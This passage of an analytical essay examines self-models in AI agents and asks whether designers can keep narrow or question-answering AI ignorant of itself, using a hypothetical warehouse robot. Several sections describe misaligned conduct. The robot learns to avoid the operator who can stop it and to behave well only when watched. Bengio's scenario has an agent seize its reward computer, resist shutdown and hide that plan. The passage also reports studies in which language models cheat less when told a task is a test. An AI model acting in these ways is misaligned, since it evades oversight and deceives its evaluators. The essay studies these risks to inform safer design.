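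Suppose Self-AIXI considers two policies for a junction and gives them equal weight at first. One takes the good turning 90% of the time and the other 20%. After the agent takes the good turning once, the first policy's weight rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%, and the agent expects to take the good turning next time with a probability of about 77%. Like Sarsa, it values the junction according to how it expects to act there. If the good turning is worth 10 points and the other is worth nothing, it values reaching the junction at 7.7 points. It would therefore prefer another route worth a guaranteed 8 points, whereas AIXI would value the junction at the full 10.

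With more experience, its predictions should improve. Catt and colleagues state that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, so it eventually does as well as an agent that searches through all possible futures. AIXI can already work out what will happen later through this search, but the self-model replaces the search and takes less computation. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan similarly, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow.

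*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that the original proof relied on unjustified assumptions and repairs it by having the agent sometimes act at random. In the junction example, this exploration might matter because an agent that always takes the other route learns nothing more about what it would do there. With random actions, the agent provably ends up close to optimal, though not exactly optimal.

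Another difficulty is that the agent's true policy must be among those it considers. Self-AIXI's own policy depends on its predictions about all the candidates, so it tends to be more complex than any of them. Researchers avoid this problem with reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program might ask the oracle what the program will do and then do the opposite. No definite answer would be right in such cases, so the oracle answers at random. With such an oracle, an agent can include itself among the policies it considers without contradiction.

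*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI models its own policy separately from its environment, so it still doesn't represent itself as part of the world. Such an agent could predict its next hundred choices but couldn't represent the destruction of the computer that makes them. The paper instead describes agents that predict their own actions as part of the universe they inhabit.

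Self-modeling matters most when an agent meets others like itself. If two robots with the same program meet in a corridor, each one's choice is evidence about what the other will do. A robot that treats its own choices as separate from the world cannot use that evidence. Even then, the benefit depends on the situation, and a robot that works alone would not get it.

### Why self-models are partial

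A model of everything in a controller would have to include the model itself, the model's model of itself, and so on without end. Part of the problem is limited memory. Suppose a system has 12 bits of memory, and 10 of them belong to a monitor meant to record the state of the whole system. The system has 4,096 possible states and the monitor has only 1,024, so the monitor must record some different states as the same. If it used all 10 bits to record its own state, it would have none left to record the other two bits.

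A fixed program can, however, contain a complete description of itself. Programmers have written programs that print their own source code. Such a program has no room for a separate, complete record of what it is doing at each moment. Simulating the whole decision process to predict a decision does not help either, because on the same computer the simulation would take at least as long as the decision.

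In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) use a model of physical interactions to prove a more general limit. Extra abilities to observe, represent or control the rest of a system can never give one component a complete representation of the whole system. They conclude that self-representation can at best be heuristic, a rule of thumb that may fail.

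These limits don't count against the kind of self-model that helps with control, because it can be incomplete. Piefke's agent needed only rough hints about which of 64 positions its window was in, and Graziano's schema is a sketch by design. But the limits do mean that step 1 of the four-step argument can't require a complete model. If controlling a system well required one, no agent could do so for a system that included itself, and step 3 would rule out competent people as well as competent robots.

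Partial models avoid the regress because they leave out most of the controller. The second program, which slows the robot arm on days when it performs badly, can work from a single number, the share of the last hundred movements that overshot. When the program slows the arm, fewer movements overshoot and the number falls, so the number reflects the program's influence without describing the program. If the program began to miscount, the fault would not show up in the number.

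## What follows for AI designed to lack self-knowledge

Designers of domain-restricted AI mostly want to exclude factual self-knowledge, not a body model. Their proposals differ in what they would exclude, and most involve no body.

### What the proposals would keep out

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed an oracle (a system that only answers questions) whose model of the world gives the oracle itself no special status. It would learn by predicting missing pieces of data, such as text from the internet. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that the computer hosted an AI project, but nothing in its model would mark the project as "me". To find a cure for a disease, its operators would ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. Byrnes thought such a system would not deceive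 people or try to preserve itself, because it would not know that it was a physical computation.

A reader objected that nobody knows how to build a self-unaware system or predict whether a given system will be one. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a good predictor may well learn that it does. Later that year, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes called self-unawareness unnecessary. He also thought that cutting off information about the system's own workings might make its world model worse, because knowing how one came to believe something is useful. Instead, he proposed that people choose the training data in advance, freeze the world model after training, allow the system only to answer questions, and ask only about worlds without advanced AI. He later added that he was no longer excited about this direction.

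Other researchers are more concerned about an AI's knowledge of people. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. If the AI knows nothing about people, their approval of its design is good evidence that the design works. But an AI with a detailed model of what people approve of may have found a bad design that looks good. The STEM AI proposal would avoid this by training a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and using tools to check its internal workings for signs that it considers anything else. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that some knowledge of people may get in anyway, because even a puzzle contains a little information about whoever set it.

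The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its world model generates possible explanations of the available data, and its inference machine uses them to calculate the probability of an answer to a question. The system treats each question afresh and has no lasting goals. It also has no built-in situational awareness, which is roughly knowledge of facts about itself and its present circumstances. The long-term plan is to train such a system from scratch. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt an existing general model to check the actions of other AIs, so this first version could start with what that model had already learned about AI systems.

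| Proposal | What it would exclude | Body or control loop |
|---|---|---|
| Self-unaware oracle | Any special status for itself in its world model | None |
| STEM AI | Everything outside its technical fields, especially people | None |
| Kumar and Garrabrant's approach | Models of people | Not specified |
| Scientist AI | Situational awareness and lasting goals | None of its own, but it could check an agent's actions |

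The four-step argument is about embodied agents, so it does not apply to a system that only answers questions. But people could turn such a system into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe software that repeatedly queries Scientist AI about what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer and feeds the results back in. Those results could give the combined system situational awareness. Byrnes thought that a self-unaware agent, unlike a question-answering oracle, would immediately start to model itself.

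The argument applies more directly to narrow agents, such as self-driving cars and laboratory robots. Bengio and colleagues think these agents might be safe to operate if their knowledge and actions stay within their field. But they warn that narrow agents with complementary skills could work together against people, and that one might find a way to build a more capable version of itself.

### Facts and the link to oneself

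Perry's shopper knew that somebody's sugar was leaking before he realised that it was his own. Factual self-knowledge similarly requires both facts about some system, such as that unit 12 is under test until Friday, and a link between those facts and the system's own commands. Byrnes's oracle would have the facts but not the link. A domain-restricted robot that keeps track of its own movements already has most of the link, so its designers have to keep out the facts.

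A robot can establish the link quickly. Suppose a warehouse has 20 robots that all receive live video of the floor from a ceiling camera. Every second, each robot turns left, turns right, goes straight on or stops, with equal probability and independently of the others. If one robot compares its own commands with the video, each of the other 19 has a one-in-four chance of matching them in any second. After five seconds, the chance that any of the 19 has matched every time is less than 2%. If the robot that has matched every time is labelled "unit 12" in the video, the first robot can apply everything it knows about unit 12 to itself.

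If the AI knows nothing about unit 12, it learns only its position on the floor. A robot arm's joint model contains lengths, torques and delays, and nobody could work out from these that engineers had trained the arm's program or that today's work was a test. Step 4 of the argument is a problem for domain-restricted AI only if the self-model that competence requires includes facts such as how the system was trained or whether it is being tested.

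### A warehouse robot with a growing domain

The number of such facts a robot picks up depends on its domain. Suppose unit 12 starts work in a closed aisle with no people, computers or other robots, moving boxes from shelves to a conveyor belt. To do this well, it may need to register how heavy its load is, how much charge its battery has left and whether its gripper has worn smooth. These are all facts about its body.

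The company then moves Unit 12 to the main floor with the 19 other robots. Unit 12 now has to predict their movements, and it must not treat its own image in the ceiling picture as another robot to steer around. To do this, it needs to distinguish the robot its commands move from the others, but it does not need to represent any robot, including itself, as having a program.

When people start working on the same floor, unit 12 probably needs a model of people too. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this of agents that operate directly in the real world. The robot could then start to behave in ways that designers fear, still without knowing that it is an AI. Suppose its shortest route passes an operator's desk and saves 24 seconds per trip. On 2% of those trips, the operator stops the robot for a 30-minute inspection, which adds an average of 36 seconds per trip. If unit 12 learns by trial and error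 to move as many boxes as possible, it will learn to take the longer route and avoid the person who can stop it, just by associating the desk with lost time.

The designers could remove this incentive by not counting inspection time, which would make the short route better again. But if inspectors also score how neatly unit 12 stacks boxes, it could learn to stack them neatly only when somebody is watching. To do that, it would need some model of what people can see, but it wouldn't need a concept of a test.

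Next, the company puts unit 12 in charge of charging and repairs for all the robots. Unit 12's model now includes the computers that run the robots, the power supply and the technicians who install new software. Its records show that unit 12 stops whenever one particular computer loses power, and that it drives differently after an update. Since it knows which robot is unit 12, it could work out where its own commands come from. Its controller is now part of the world it models, as in embedded agency.

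Bengio and colleagues explain why this could be dangerous. Reinforcement learning theory assumes that the source of reward is outside the agent's environment, but for a general agent, the computer that stores the reward is inside it. An agent that maximised its long-term reward might therefore do best by taking control of that computer and preventing anyone from switching it off. It would also have a reason to hide this plan until it was likely to succeed. To foresee this, an agent would need to understand computing and machine learning well. Unit 12 knows only that the robots stop when the computer does. In a power cut, it might still give that computer priority over the lights, because more boxes move when the computer is on.

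Finally, the company lets unit 12 read staff messages so that it can respond to changes in orders. In one message, a manager writes that unit 12 is on trial until Friday. If the robot understands what a trial is, it now has the factual self-knowledge that its designers wanted to leave out. It never needed this knowledge to move boxes or schedule repairs, but got it from messages that the company had supplied for another purpose.

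### Where factual self-knowledge comes from today

General language models, such as chatbots, show that factual self-knowledge does not require a body. They learn from text that includes descriptions of AI systems and of how companies train and test them. Their developers then train them to answer as AI assistants, which connects those descriptions to the models themselves. Current models often act on this knowledge. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes results for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal workings reviewed transcripts of automated audits. In 43% of them, the investigator found evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%.

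The effect on behaviour can be large. peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, a task that it could complete by cheating, and reported the results in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark for agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the research very tentative, and this comparison used only one task.

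Robots can acquire factual self-knowledge the same way chatbots do. Developers often build vision-language-action models by taking a model trained on web text and images and training it further to control a robot. Such a robot could know about AI testing before it first moves. The theorems about control have no bearing on this knowledge, because it comes from the text rather than from the demands of movement.

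Designers who want an ignorant robot therefore have to choose its training data carefully. Kumar and Garrabrant think that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual environments is much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. It is probably also much less likely to learn facts about AI. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a non-agentic general AI generate training data for a narrow one, in a field that does not involve skills such as persuasion and hacking. But a robot trained without ordinary text would be much worse at following ordinary instructions. Unit 12 might need a fixed list of commands, which staff would have to learn.

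### Design choices that reduce the need for a self-model

Other design choices affect how much a robot has to model itself to do its job.

An agent can be optimal at goals for the next step alone without having learned any of the environment's transition probabilities. Unit 12 could receive instructions such as "move forward one metre" and "close the gripper", but a person or another program would have to plan the sequence. If a person did this, the robot would save little labour. If another program did it, that program would have the long-term goals and might need a model of unit 12's body to pursue them. Without a planner, a robot that always put its box in the nearest space could block its way to a space it needed later.

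**Full observation.** An agent needs to remember a condition of its body only if it can't observe that condition when it has to act. With a scale in its gripper, unit 12 would not have to remember how heavy its load felt at pickup. Information about its body would still affect its choices, but through a labelled input that engineers could record. But sensors cost money and break, and some conditions are hard to measure directly. A weak motor might be noticeable only when the robot tried to climb a ramp.

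If a robot's body doesn't change, engineers can build its measurements into the policy, but the robot then can't adapt to a worn wheel or a heavier gripper. Technicians have to keep all 20 robots close to their original condition, or remeasure them and adjust their programs. That may be practical in a warehouse, but it would be much harder on the sea floor.

Erasing unit 12's memory after each task would stop the robot from building up a picture of itself over several weeks, but it could still pick itself out in the ceiling picture within the first five seconds of the next task. The robot would also lose useful information. If it needed two minutes of driving to estimate how much a worn wheel slipped, and each task lasted ten minutes, it would lack a good estimate for a fifth of the time. Erasing its memory would achieve little if it could read a log of its earlier tasks.

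Engineers could build **a separate state estimator**, such as a Kalman filter, that gives the policy a short list of named quantities like position, load and wheel slip. If the policy has no memory and receives only this list and its current goal, engineers can check what information it has. But they have to decide in advance what to list. If they leave out motor temperature, the policy can't allow for overheating. The names can also be misleading. If engineers train the estimator and the policy together, a number labelled "wheel slip" may come to carry other information that helps the policy, such as whether an inspector is nearby.

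**Leaving computing hardware out of the modelled world** is the most direct response to the danger that Bengio and colleagues describe. A robot that doesn't represent its own computer can't plan to control it or protect it, so it would need fixed rules for protection, such as stopping when its processor overheats. Designers also can't guarantee that a learned model will leave the computer out. If a camera can see a warning light on the computer, and the light comes on just before the robots stop, the model may learn the connection. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes mentions a subtler case, in which a system finds patterns in how long its own memory takes to read.

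Engineers could hide the computer from unit 12 by moving it to another building. But commands and sensor readings would then have to travel over a network, which adds delay. Longer delays make it more useful for a controller to predict the robot's movements, so hiding the computer could mean that the robot needs a better model of its body.

### The case for an explicit self-model

All these measures assume that it is better for a robot to know less about itself. One could argue that designers should give it an explicit self-model that they can inspect, because otherwise it may develop a hidden one. In the fork test, networks with memory stored whether their controls were swapped, although nobody had designed them to. If information about the robot helps with a task, the robot may learn it anyway, and engineers who left it out of the design may not know where to find it. They may not be able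 to rely on monitoring to catch the consequences, either. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, find that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

Engineers can compare an explicit self-model with the real robot, correct it after a repair and consult it after an accident. But a robot given one can still develop another. Unit 12's network could learn its own estimate of wheel slip and use that instead of the explicit model's estimate. Engineers could check for this by changing the explicit model's estimate and seeing whether the robot drove differently.

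There is a good case for making body models explicit, along with simple controller models such as a record of recent errors, because a competent robot may need these anyway. The case is weaker for factual self-knowledge, which unit 12 could do without. A variable recording whether unit 12 was on trial would give it the information its designers wanted to withhold.

It may be too late to aim for ignorance in general language models. Developers can instead try to make a model behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Under Anthropic's published principles, its models are allowed to notice tests but should behave consistently. cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much Mythos 5.2's awareness of tests changed its behaviour, or in which direction.

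This would be easier to measure in unit 12 if the robot did have an explicit "on trial" variable. Engineers could run the same task with the variable set each way and compare the results, although the comparison would mean little if the robot had another way to tell whether it was on trial.
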